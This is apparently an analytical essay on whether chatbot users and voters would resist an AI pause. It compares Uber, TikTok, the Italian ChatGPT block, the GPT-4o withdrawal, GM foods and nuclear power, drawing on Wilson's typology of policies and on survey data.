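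Many people also have no firm opinion. In King's College London's April survey, between a quarter and a third took neither side on each statement about AI. In Annenberg's repeated interviews, people who did have a view seemed to hold it fairly steadily. The correlation between their spring and summer answers was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. These opinions were nearly as stable as reports of how often people used AI (0.66), while views on local data centres were less stable (0.55).

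American voters who want AI slowed have no obvious party to support. In the September poll that Labow describes, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could be trusted to do a good job. Companies would also have difficulty mobilising their heaviest users against restraint. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI outnumbered those who thought it had done too much by about ten to one.

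## When users defend a product against restrictions

A restriction that most users would accept can still fail if a few of them fight it hard enough. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson developed a theory that helps predict who will fight.

### Who pays and who benefits

Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a small group or are spread across most of the population. That gives four kinds of politics:

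| | Costs spread widely | Costs fall on a small group |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits spread widely** | Majoritarian politics, such as state pensions | Entrepreneurial politics, such as pollution rules for carmakers |
| **Benefits go to a small group** | Client politics, such as farm subsidies | Interest-group politics, such as a law making employers give workers notice of a plant closure |

People with a lot at stake have good reason to organise. When a cost or benefit is spread across a whole country, few people bother, because each can leave the work to others and still share the result. This makes it hard to pass a law that benefits everyone slightly but costs a few companies a lot. *The Study of American Government* (2017), a textbook chapter, explains that such laws usually need either a shock or a campaigner who can build a majority, like the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Love Canal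 in New York State was one such shock. After toxic waste leaked into backyards there, Congress made the oil and chemical industries pay towards cleaning up such sites.

How people react to a restriction depends on who they think will pay for it. Drivers who believe the manufacturer will pay for pollution controls will react differently from drivers who expect cars to cost more.

A nuclear freeze was entrepreneurial politics in that it would have cost weapons contractors and a few towns a great deal of money, while everyone would have benefited from a lower risk of war. But Reagan and other opponents argued that a freeze would make the whole country less safe, a harm everyone would share. To the extent that voters believed them, the freeze became majoritarian politics, a dispute among the general public about which policy was safer.

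A pause on AI is also meant to benefit almost everyone, by lowering the risk of catastrophe, at a heavy cost to AI companies. But here millions of users might lose something too. Most would lose little, so Wilson's reasoning suggests that the opposition would come from the companies and the small minority of users who value AI very highly.

How much users lose also depends on the baseline. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, criticised Wilson for not specifying one. In Sweden, a cut in a high tax rate seemed to benefit a few people at everyone else's expense, but those few were still paying heavily compared with having no income tax. If a pause leaves existing chatbots running, users lose nothing compared with today, but they might lose a lot compared with the chatbots they would otherwise have had in three years. A company that wants its users to fight a pause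 therefore has reason to emphasise those later chatbots.

### Companies with customers on their side

Companies can also organise their users. Culpepper and Thelen (2019), in *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, argue that some technology companies have "platform power", which is political power that comes from consumers who depend on them. Customers usually don't have to do anything, because politicians expect voters to object to losing next-day delivery and so don't propose a rule that would end it.

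Users will defend a product against restrictions only if they both like it and depend on it. People love Lego, but they can get through a day without it. Electricity is essential, but most customers don't love the company that supplies it, and they want the government to stop it from overcharging them. Amazon's customers both like the service and arrange their lives around it, so they tend to resent a government that interferes.

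Users may stop resenting restrictions on a product if they start thinking as citizens. When Uber arrived in Denmark, its opponents suggested that it was cheap partly because many drivers were not paying tax. Denmark's largest union hired a comic actor to star in films as "Poul Uberman", an Uber enthusiast whose colleagues and mother-in-law pointed out what tax evasion was doing to public services. The films had more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber pulled out in 2017. In many American cities, by contrast, Uber had persuaded people that the choice was between a convenient new service and an inefficient taxi monopoly.

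The outcome also depends on who makes the decision. In 2015 Facebook urged Indians to support Free Basics, a free but limited package of internet services, and many sent the telecoms regulator comments that the company had drafted. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll", and ruled against the scheme the following February. Regulators and courts don't have to win elections, so Culpepper and Thelen expect them to be the greatest threat to these companies.

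Culpepper and Thelen offer these cases as illustrations because the companies were too new for a systematic test. *The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2022) finds less company power in New York, Madrid and Berlin, where Uber often adapted to local rules while continuing to challenge them. Google's lobbying in Australia also had limited success. According to Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers rights in California*, Google used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Parliament passed the law in February 2021, with some concessions to technology companies.

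### Uber's riders in New York

New York City tried twice to cap the number of ride-hailing cars, which makes it a useful test of what users can prevent.

In 2015 New York Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill that would have limited each Uber base with more than 500 vehicles to 1% growth while the city studied traffic. Uber said its bases were growing by about 3% a month, so they would have reached the limit in around ten days. The bill would not have taken away any rides that were already available, but Uber made riders feel the future loss by adding a "de Blasio" tab to its New York app, which showed the longer waits it expected if the bill passed (Lorenzetti, 2015, *Uber faces off with New York mayor*).

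The speaker of the city council told de Blasio on 21 July that she had the votes for the cap but was losing support, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The next day the city dropped the cap for the length of a four-month study, and Uber agreed to hand over data on its rides. It is hard to say how much the riders contributed to this, because Uber also spent $3 million on advertising, using some of it to accuse the mayor of ignoring minority riders outside Manhattan, and the state governor took the company's side.

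Three years later the council voted 39 to 6 to stop licensing new ride-hailing vehicles for a year. By then about 80,000 were on the road, carrying 17 million rides a month (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*). More people depended on the service than in 2015, which should have made a cap harder to pass.

The argument about drivers had changed. The cap came with a minimum wage for them, and Reuters' *New York City votes to cap Uber, Lyft vehicle licenses* (2018) describes falling incomes and a run of driver deaths that the New York Taxi Workers Alliance had publicised. Councillors could now vote for a cap to help drivers in trouble, much as Danish unions had made Uber a question of fairness. Seidl (2022), in *The politics of platform capitalism*, also concludes from New York that the success of regulation depends on whether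 its supporters can build a broad coalition.

Most of the six councillors who voted against the cap were worried about riders in outer boroughs with poor public transport, according to The Bond Buyer's *New York's e-hail cap may set pattern for infrastructure management*. A Manhattan resident could take the subway or hail a yellow cab instead, but someone in southern Queens might have had neither option.

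The cap has lasted, and the city's taxi regulator made it permanent in 2019, as Auto Rental News reported. In 2023 the regulator tried to issue unlimited licences for electric cars, but a judge blocked the plan. The head of the drivers' alliance spoke of protecting the cap that drivers had won, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Judge Blocks City From Its Plan to Issue Unlimited EV Uber Lyft* (2023). The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026) still regularly reviews whether to issue more licences. Drivers who already had licences gained from the scarcity, so the cap had created a group with a strong interest in keeping it. An AI pause would need such a group too. It isn't obvious who that would be, though workers who expect AI to replace them are the most likely candidates.

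### TikTok and the calls to Congress

On 7 March 2024, TikTok showed many American users a message warning that Congress was planning to ban the app. The bill would have forced TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app or see it removed from American app stores. The message asked for users' postcodes and offered to connect them to their representatives. Congressional offices received a flood of calls, some from children.

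The calls backfired, at least at first. A House committee approved the bill the same day by 50 to 0, and the full House passed it the following week by 352 to 65. Several members said they were worried about exactly this ability of a Chinese-controlled app to get their constituents to call Congress at a moment's notice. In Culpepper and Thelen's terms, TikTok had appealed to people as consumers but reminded lawmakers to think about national security. President Biden signed a revised version in April.

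The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and TikTok went offline for several hours. It returned after Trump, who was about to take office, promised a reprieve. As president, he repeatedly ordered officials not to enforce the law, until a group of mostly non-Chinese investors took control of the American business in January 2026. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20%.

So users failed to stop the law but kept the app. Their numbers probably helped. Trump had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by the end of 2024 he was crediting it with winning him young voters. He had other motives too, including trade talks with China. Pew's polls show public support for a ban falling from 50% in March 2023 to 32% in the summer of 2024. By then, only about one in ten users supported it, compared with roughly four in ten non-users. That gap is far larger than the one Annenberg found between AI users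 and non-users on regulation, perhaps because Pew asked about losing the app itself. But the campus experiment on TikTok suggests that people can fight a ban on something they would not miss much if everyone lost it.

The TikTok law is a warning for campaigners who want an AI pause enforced over several years. After Congress passes a law, a president has to keep enforcing it while users notice its effects.

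### When chatbot users lost something

Governments and companies have also taken chatbots away, though never for long from many people.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the decision disproportionate. Many users got around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found a rise in searches for virtual private networks, which make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. They also found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered.

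OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy notices and a form for refusing the use of personal data in training. As in India, an independent regulator had acted without needing voters' approval. But it wanted better data protection rather than an end to ChatGPT, so its success doesn't show that a regulator could keep a popular chatbot off the market for years. Users also couldn't evade a pause on training as easily, because a virtual private network only gives them access to models that already run abroad.

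In August 2025 OpenAI itself removed several older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. One was GPT-4o, which many users found warmer and wanted to keep even though GPT-5 was generally more capable. Some compared losing it to losing a friend. Users complained in large numbers online and threatened to cancel their subscriptions, and within about a day Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

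That complicates the finding by Egan and colleagues that consumers treat chatbot services as close substitutes. Most do, but a person who values a particular model's manner can't get it from a rival. Such users seem to be few. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. They protested again, but the company did not reverse its decision. Their earlier protest had won a six-month delay from a company that could lose their money. They did not have to persuade a majority of voters, which they might not have managed.

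On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, so it was a natural basis for the subscribers' complaint. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety.

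A few people can bring a lawsuit, so this one is very weak evidence of what most users want. But it could still obstruct a voluntary slowdown if it made companies afraid to coordinate. A pause required by law would be much less exposed to such suits, because companies obeying a statute are not conspiring with each other. Culpepper and Thelen describe an alliance between customers and companies, but in this suit the customers are attacking the companies for being too willing to slow down.

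### Users who cannot vote

Restrictions on children have been easier to pass. Australia's parliament banned social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, with support from both main parties, and about three quarters of the public favoured the ban in a YouGov poll that month. It took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, but the Becker Friedman Institute found that most 14- and 15-year-olds did not comply. Two teenagers challenged the law in the High Court, one of the few ways that people too young to vote could oppose it.

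In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced restrictions on students' use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). Some of the keenest users of chatbots lost access to them in class and could not vote to get it back.

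The users' lack of a vote cannot fully explain why these restrictions passed, because Australia let 16- and 17-year-olds keep their accounts although they cannot vote until they are 18. The users were also children, and adults accept limits on children's freedom that they would not accept on their own. Many parents want such limits, as Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues found with students' use of AI. Parents vote, and a school ban affects them little, since they can still use a chatbot at work.

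Adults who live elsewhere are a better comparison. Guests on Airbnb, a website for renting rooms and homes, mostly vote in other places, while Uber's riders are largely local. Culpepper and Thelen point out that mayors in several countries have regulated Airbnb more strictly than Uber. In New York, hotel unions, tenants and housing campaigners joined forces against Airbnb, and its scattered customers could put little pressure on local politicians. Airbnb then took its case to the European Union, where its customers were voters too, and won rulings that limited what cities could do.

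Airbnb also took homes off the rental market, which gave residents their own reason to object. Votes are therefore only part of the explanation, but the comparison suggests they matter. Campaigners for a pause can't count on this advantage, because most chatbot users are adults who would be voting on restrictions to tools they use.

### Products people use and products people defend

Wide use alone does not make people defend a product. After news broke in 2018 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, 56% of American adults in a poll cited by Culpepper and Thelen named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Google came second, with 5%. Most users kept their accounts, but California passed a strict online privacy law in about a week with support from both parties. People had little reason to oppose the law because it left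 Facebook running.

People are more likely to defend a product when a restriction would disrupt something they do often and they have nothing as good to switch to. Both were true for people in New York's outer boroughs and for users who wanted GPT-4o and no other model. People may also resist a restriction that lets them keep the product but makes it annoying to use, as motorists have with speed limiters and with cars that would not start until they buckled up. A company can turn users' annoyance into political pressure by telling them whom to call, if they trust the company more than the government.

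Chatbots meet these conditions only in part. A ban on all AI tools would leave the heaviest users without a close substitute, but a halt to training stronger models would not interrupt what anyone does now. AI companies also have less goodwill to draw on. In 2018, 74% of people in many countries trusted the technology industry to do what was right, according to a survey by the public relations firm Edelman that Culpepper and Thelen cite. This year, in response to a different question, only 27% of Americans told Gallup that they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

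The companies can reach their users. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (2018) found that the politics of Uber did not fit existing models of regulation, because the company first ignored the old rules and then fought over new ones when it already had a large business. Similarly, AI companies' products spread before governments had decided how to treat them. OpenAI could show every ChatGPT user a version of the "de Blasio" tab, listing what next year's model would have done for them. Altman and Amodei would find it harder to make that appeal convincingly now that both have publicly said AI development should slow down.

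## Genetically modified crops: a product with little benefit for the shopper

In the late 1990s campaigners drove most genetically modified (GM) food out of European supermarkets, and hardly any shoppers objected. Scientists make a GM plant by altering its genes in a laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. People who believe consumer benefits protect a technology from campaigners often cite this case, because the first GM foods had almost no benefits that shoppers could notice.

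### Who gained from the first crops

Monsanto's GM soya tolerated the company's own weedkiller, Roundup, so a farmer could spray a whole field and kill the weeds without killing the crop. Bt maize, another GM crop, made its own insecticide. *The uptake of new crop science* (Paarlberg, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2023) describes soya fields almost free of weeds after one or two sprays. Seven years after GM soya seed went on sale, American farmers were planting it on three quarters of their soya land. Some farmers in Brazil and India planted smuggled GM seed before their governments allowed it.

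Shoppers could gain only if the crops made food cheaper. *Patent Protection and Project Management in the Development of New Crop Varieties* (King and Klotz-Ingram, 2001), a draft case study, mentions conflicting estimates of how much consumers gained from weedkiller-tolerant soya. Some economists thought the gain was negligible, while others thought consumers gained substantially more than farmers and seed companies did. Even if the higher estimate is right, shoppers received this direct benefit as a tiny reduction in the price of cooking oil and biscuits, which almost nobody noticed.

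### How Europe stopped approving new GM crops

In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably killed people who ate infected beef, after years of telling the public that beef was safe. American GM soya began arriving in Europe the same year, mixed with ordinary soya. Paarlberg and colleagues think the timing made people suspicious of all GM food, and Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth were ready to campaign against it.

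In 1997 Austria and Luxembourg banned a Bt maize that the European Union (EU) had approved. In Britain in 1998 the frozen-food chain Iceland, whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, removed GM ingredients from its own-brand food. Larger supermarkets followed, mainly to avoid losing customers, according to *Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell, 2000). The withdrawals strengthened shoppers' existing fears, because people in Gaskell's focus groups took them as proof that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

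British newspapers covered GM food so heavily in early 1999 that Parliament's science office published a study of the coverage, Durant and Lindsey's *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (2000). In February a minister told the House of Commons that the only GM foods on sale were a tomato paste, soya and maize (Hansard, 1999).

Sources give different dates for the start of the EU's moratorium on new GM products. Vickner (2003) puts it in 1998, and *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, implies the same by describing the moratorium as three years old in early 2001. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* gives 1999. The dates differ because no law created the moratorium. The EU approved its last GM plant under the old rules in October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter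 rules on labelling and tracing GM products. The European Commission ended the halt in May 2004, after about five and a half years without approvals, by allowing imports of a GM sweetcorn.

Like the pause that many AI campaigners want, the moratorium stopped new products and left existing ones legal. Spanish farmers went on growing a GM maize that the EU had already approved, although Vickner describes the moratorium as one on planting. European livestock also continued to eat imported GM soya, and their meat and milk needed no label. Livestock farmers had a lot to lose from more expensive feed. Restraint was much stricter for food that shoppers could identify and refuse.

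### What Europeans thought of the technology

The most detailed evidence on public opinion comes from surveys that the social psychologist George Gaskell and an international team designed for the European Commission. In November 1999 they asked people in 15 countries whether each of seven uses of biotechnology was useful, risky and morally acceptable, and whether governments and others should encourage it.

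Four yes-or-no answers can combine in sixteen ways, but only three combinations were common. Supporters called a use beneficial, safe and moral. Risk-tolerant supporters agreed, except that they thought it risky. Opponents considered it useless, risky and immoral. The table covers the four uses that the team had also asked about in 1996:

| Use of biotechnology | Supporters, 1999 | Risk-tolerant supporters, 1999 | Opponents, 1999 | Opponents, 1996 |
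|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 51% | 41% | 8% | 7% |
| Medicines | 40% | 47% | 13% | 9% |
| Crops | 34% | 33% | 34% | 21% |
| Food | 22% | 25% | 53% | 39% |

These percentages leave out everyone whose answers did not fit one of the three patterns. For food, that was more than half the sample, so the opponents in the table made up only 24% of all the people interviewed.

The medicines question described putting human genes into bacteria to make products such as insulin for diabetics. Most people accepted this, including many who thought it risky, but rejected the same kind of technology in food. *When is genetic modification socially acceptable?*, a later survey of 964 people, also found more support for medical uses, with 62% accepting genetic modification for human medicine and 48% for fruit and vegetables. *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture*, a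 review of Polish research, describes the same pattern.

No sizeable group supported a use that it considered useless or immoral, but perceived risk did not rule out support. A vague feeling that GM food was unnatural was not enough to make people oppose it either, since half of its supporters agreed that it threatened the natural order.

Gaskell, Allum and colleagues (2004), in *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception*, looked more closely at food. They divided respondents by whether they thought GM food would benefit many people and whether they thought it endangered future generations, leaving out those who were neutral or unsure:

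| | Saw a risk | Saw no risk |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a benefit | 18% of respondents, of whom 52% supported GM food | 14% of respondents, of whom 81% supported it |
| Saw no benefit | 62% of respondents, of whom 17% supported it | 6% of respondents, of whom 27% supported it |

Among people who saw a risk, support for GM food was 35 percentage points higher if they also saw a benefit. Among people who saw no benefit, support was only 10 points higher if they also saw no risk. Governments and companies had been trying to persuade Europeans that GM food was safe, but most did not see why anyone needed it. Gaskell and colleagues compare GM food with mobile phones, which kept spreading despite warnings about brain damage because people found them useful.

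The direction of cause is uncertain, however, because people who disliked GM food for other reasons may have denied that it had benefits, as the affect heuristic would predict. Timing is a bigger problem for the theory. Shoppers got just as little from GM soya in 1996 as in 1999, yet opposition rose sharply between those years. The lack of benefit cannot explain the rise by itself, although it may explain why so few people defended GM food when the scares came.

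### The tomato purée

One GM food did offer shoppers a benefit. In February 1996 Sainsbury's put tins of GM tomato purée on sale in 100 supermarkets, according to the Sainsbury Archive, and Safeway sold it too. Scientists at the University of Nottingham and the company Zeneca had suppressed a gene that makes ripe tomatoes go soft, which reduced waste and processing costs. The tins were clearly labelled as containing genetically modified tomatoes.

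Goddard (1998) reported in *A puree genius at his work* that a tin of GM purée cost 29p and held 170 grams, while the same money bought 142 grams of ordinary purée. That made the GM purée about 16% cheaper by weight. The two chains had sold 1.6 million tins by July 1998. King and Klotz-Ingram estimate that the GM purée had 60% to 65% of the market for tinned purée that year, which works out at 12% to 16% of all purée, since most people bought tubes or jars.

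Quaife, in *Big brother doesn't understand you*, doubts that these sales showed acceptance. People involved in the launch told Quaife they had pressed the supplier to take two pence off the price and had picked stores in student towns, where customers were short of money and open to new products. Some shoppers would also have picked up a tin without thinking about genetics. These are good reasons not to treat the sales as a measure of public opinion. But the low price was the benefit to shoppers, and plenty of them bought a clearly labelled GM food to get it.

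In August 1998 Arpad Pusztai, a scientist in Scotland, said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in an experiment. Later analysis found that the data did not support this conclusion, but sales of GM tomato purée fell steeply that autumn, according to *The case of the FLAVR SAVR tomato* (2000). Total sales had only just passed 1.8 million tins by early 1999, which implies about 55,000 tins a month up to July 1998 and roughly half as many afterwards, though a shortage of GM tomatoes may have contributed to the drop. The supermarkets then stopped selling the purée.

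Shoppers had little reason to defend the GM purée. The extra 28 grams in each tin were worth less than 6p, so a household that used a tin a month lost about 70p a year, and ordinary purée was on the same shelf. Hansard records an MP telling the Commons in 2000 that shoppers had preferred the GM purée's flavour and texture, but one of Quaife's interviewees who had tasted it noticed hardly any difference. The case shows that a scare can outweigh a very small benefit when shoppers have a perfect substitute, but it is much weaker evidence about products that people would miss.

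### The fruit stalls

John Knight, a marketing researcher in New Zealand, and colleagues tested a larger benefit. In an early experiment by Knight, Mather and Holdsworth (2005), about 30% of consumers were willing to buy GM cherries that were cheaper or had not been sprayed. Scitizen's *GM Food With Consumer Benefits Proves Popular Choice* (2007) describes the roadside stalls the team then set up in New Zealand and five European countries.

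Customers chose between fruit labelled organic, fruit labelled conventional, and fruit labelled both spray-free and genetically modified, and the prices changed after every 50 customers. If anyone asked, the sellers explained that the GM fruit made its own insecticide. Bt maize does this too, but the sellers presented it as a benefit to the person eating the fruit. All the fruit was actually ordinary, according to The Fish Site. Customers learned they were in an experiment only after choosing, and then paid the lowest price on display.

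In all, 2,736 people visited the stalls. When the three kinds of fruit cost the same, organic fruit sold best in every country. When organic fruit cost 15% more than conventional fruit and GM fruit cost 15% less, GM fruit had the largest share in New Zealand, Sweden and Germany, and at least 30% in Britain and France. A reviewer complained that the researchers had not made clear that GM fruit had the lowest share in all six countries, presumably meaning when prices were equal.

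So a lower price and the absence of pesticides together won over many customers, though usually not a majority. Surveys suggest that the absence of pesticides mattered more than the price. In a European survey published in 2006, 51% of people said they would definitely or probably buy GM food if it contained fewer pesticide residues, and 36% if it was cheaper. Better taste seemed less persuasive in the late 1990s, when only three in ten Europeans told interviewers they would want tastier GM fruit, according to Patel.

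People who buy a product can still want their government to restrict it. The same 2006 survey found strong opposition to GM food in general, even though many respondents would have bought some. The stalls therefore show that a benefit can attract customers, but not that those customers would have written to a minister to keep GM fruit on sale.

### Gene-edited plants

American companies have since brought out GM produce designed for shoppers, including apples that don't turn brown, pink pineapples and a purple tomato. These have provoked little protest, but they are still niche products.

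The EU has moved towards looser rules for a newer technique, gene editing, which changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen point and often adds nothing from another species. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from the GM rules if ordinary breeding could have produced the same changes. Food made from these plants would not need a special label, though bags of seed would. Plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or make insecticide, the traits that farmers liked in the 1990s, would stay under the stricter rules.

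*Public perception of plant gene technologies worldwide* cites surveys in which the share of Europeans reluctant about GM food fell from 86% in 1999 to 60% in 2019. It also describes a Norwegian survey in which 68% viewed gene editing positively if it reduced pesticide use and crop losses, and 65% if it helped crops cope with climate change. These are mainly public benefits, so a technology can apparently gain support without specifically benefiting its buyers.

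### Why Europe and not America

Americans ate the same GM soya and maize and benefited no more from them as shoppers, yet the United States never had a moratorium. A lack of direct benefit was therefore not enough to produce restraint. Demand from American shoppers also did not save the GM foods they might have had a reason to like. *Fruits of biotechnology struggle to emerge*, a 2004 University of California press release, reports that GM field crops had flourished while GM fruit and vegetables had almost disappeared. The first GM tomato, the Flavr Savr, sold well from 1994, but its maker could not grow and distribute it at a profit.

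Gaskell and colleagues suggest that perceived benefit explains part of the difference, since 69% of Americans agreed that GM food was useful, compared with 46% of Europeans. But Americans did not get this belief from anything they noticed in a shop. They may have trusted regulators more or thought about the subject less. More than half of Americans in a 2001 poll had heard little or nothing about GM food, and the law did not require labels on it. The gap in attitudes may also be smaller than it looks, because HortiDaily reports that a Swedish team combined 241 studies and found that differently worded questions might account for Europeans' apparent hostility.

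BSE does not explain the differences between European countries very well, although it is a popular explanation for Europe's resistance and would help explain why Europeans disliked GM food more than GM crops. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet among people with one of the three common patterns of opinion, 53% of Britons were opponents, compared with 70% of Austrians and 81% of Greeks. Neither Austria nor Greece had found BSE in its own cattle by then, but Greece did have an intensive campaign against biotechnology, which led supermarkets to boycott GM food.

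Distrust of the authorities was more widespread. *Europe ambivalent on biotechnology* (1997), by Gaskell's team, describes a general lack of trust in governments' ability to deal with people's concerns. In the 1999 survey, people who trusted government, industry and shops more were less likely to be in the large group that saw a risk and no benefit. The way GM soya arrived made this distrust worse. Burke recalls in *Unnaturally concerned* that shoppers had seemed unconcerned about the labelled purée and a vegetarian cheese made with GM technology, but many were furious to learn that unlabelled GM soya was already in their food.

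The EU's voting rules then allowed five governments to block approvals of new GM crops across the EU in June 1999. Four of the five came from the five countries where Gaskell's survey found the most opposition. In Spain and Finland, opponents made up only about 30% of people whose views fit one of the common patterns of opinion, but farmers and shops there had to wait too. If approval had needed only a simple majority of governments, new GM crops might well have continued to reach the market.

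Paarlberg and colleagues list six conditions that help farmers take up a new crop, including public trust, an absence of food scares and an absence of organised opposition. GM crops met only one, an obvious benefit to farmers. A benefit to shoppers is not on the list. The theory would be hard to prove wrong, because it has six conditions and only two main cases, GM crops and the high-yielding wheat and rice of the 1960s. But it shows how many obstacles GM food faced besides offering shoppers little benefit.

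The purée offered a tiny benefit and supermarkets still removed it, which suggests that a lack of benefit was not strictly necessary for restraint either. Medicine is a better test, because Europeans judged it in the same years, after the same BSE crisis and with the same distrust of governments. They kept using insulin from modified bacteria, and most still supported genetic modification for medicines in 1999. Benefit was probably not the only reason, since patients also had doctors to advise them and few people had moral objections to treating diabetes. But it is hard to imagine campaigners getting pharmacies to drop insulin as easily as supermarkets dropped the purée. The lack of benefit to shoppers made the campaign against GM food much easier, while distrust, food scares and the power of a few governments to block approvals turned public dislike into a moratorium.

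## Nuclear power: a benefit consumers could get from other sources

Voters and governments cancelled planned reactors, closed working ones and left one finished plant unopened, and the households that used the power rarely objected strongly. If a valued benefit protects a technology, as it seems to have protected insulin made by modified bacteria, nuclear power should have been hard to restrain, because almost everyone uses electricity and notices within seconds when it stops.

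### A benefit without a label

Power stations feed a shared grid, so consumers can't tell which one supplied their electricity. When Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, homes in Munich still had power the next morning. By contrast, shoppers who liked GM tomato purée could see that it was no longer on the shelf.

Households could therefore lose from a closure mainly through a less reliable supply or a higher price. The price effect is real but erratic. In most European wholesale markets, the cheapest power stations run first, and every station receives the price of the most expensive one needed. Suppose a country has these stations (the figures are invented):

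| Source | Capacity | Price per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar | 25 gigawatts | €0 |
| Nuclear | 8 gigawatts | €10 |
| Coal | 20 gigawatts | €60 |
| Gas | 15 gigawatts | €100 |

When demand is 50 gigawatts, wind, solar, nuclear and coal can meet it, and coal sets the price at €60. Without the reactors, gas has to supply the last 5 gigawatts and the price rises to €100. But when demand is 60 gigawatts, gas sets the price at €100 with or without the reactors. Households see the average of thousands of such hours, often months later, on a bill that also includes taxes and network charges.

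Some of the harm from closing reactors doesn't appear on electricity bills. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that coal and imports had replaced most of the nuclear output Germany lost after 2011, and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. The German campaign group .ausgestrahlt argues that renewables replaced the nuclear output and also cut coal power by 38%. These claims can both be true, because coal power could have fallen further with the reactors still running. No family could connect a death from air pollution to a particular closed reactor.

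### What voters decided

These are the main national votes on nuclear power in four European countries, along with an early one in California:

| Vote | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, June 1976 | Safety conditions that could have blocked new plants and forced working ones to cut output | 67% against |
| Austria, November 1978 | Opening the finished plant at Zwentendorf | 50.5% against |
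| Sweden, March 1980 | Closing the six working reactors within ten years | 39% for, 58% for slower options |
| Italy, November 1987 | Ending the government's power to impose plant sites on local councils | About 80% for |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | A ten-year halt to new plants | 54.5% for |
| Switzerland, September 1990 | Phasing out nuclear power altogether | 53% against |
| Italy, June 2011 | Repealing a law that allowed new plants | 94% for |
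| Switzerland, November 2016 | Closing plants after 45 years | 54% against |
| Switzerland, May 2017 | An energy law that banned new plants | 58% for |

California's campaigners lost the vote on Proposition 15 by two to one but got much of what they wanted. Days before the vote, the state passed a milder law that barred new plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste, which it still has not done. Utilities finished the reactors they were already building in California but have not started another there.

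About 30,000 votes separated the two sides in Austria's referendum, so almost anything could have decided it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he would resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. Austrians gave up a plant they had already paid for, but they lost no electricity they were using, and the utilities built a coal-fired station nearby.

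Swedes voted on three plans to phase out nuclear power. The two slower plans, which allowed six more reactors to open first, together won easily. Parliament set a deadline of 2010, but that year ten of the twelve reactors were still running, and parliament dropped the phase-out.

The 94% vote for repeal in Italy's 2011 referendum overstates the opposition to nuclear power. An Italian referendum is valid only if more than half the electorate votes, so supporters of nuclear power had good reason not to vote. Turnout was 55%, so about half of eligible voters chose repeal.

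### New reactors and working ones

Campaigners usually found it easier to block new reactors than to close existing ones. Switzerland is the clearest comparison because the same people voted on both proposals on the same day in 1990. The halt to new plants passed with about 7 percentage points more support than the full phase-out, which failed. The votes of 2016 and 2017 followed the same pattern, although the 2017 law also funded renewable energy, which will have attracted some voters who cared little about reactors.

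Voters in Maine refused three times between 1980 and 1987 to close the state's only nuclear plant. In 1989, customers of Sacramento's publicly owned utility voted by 53% to 47% to close theirs, Rancho Seco. But the plant had broken down repeatedly and pushed up bills, so many had reason to think they would be better off without it.

This fits the argument that people defend benefits they already have, but there are other explanations. Closing a working plant puts its staff out of work, and the owner may demand compensation, while an unbuilt plant has no staff and may look like a poor investment anyway.

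Italy and Germany did close working reactors. Italy's 1987 referendum questions were not about closing plants, but the government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power and had shut every plant by 1990. The plants had supplied only about 5% of the country's electricity. Germany depended more on its 17 reactors, which produced more than a fifth of its electricity in 2010. It phased them out over twelve years, and by 2022 their share was down to 6.4%, according to Business Standard's *Majority of Germans oppose imminent nuclear phase-out, says survey* (2023).

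### Protest, cost and accidents

American utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, which is a reason to doubt that protesters ended the country's nuclear boom. They ordered about 40 in 1973 and two in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

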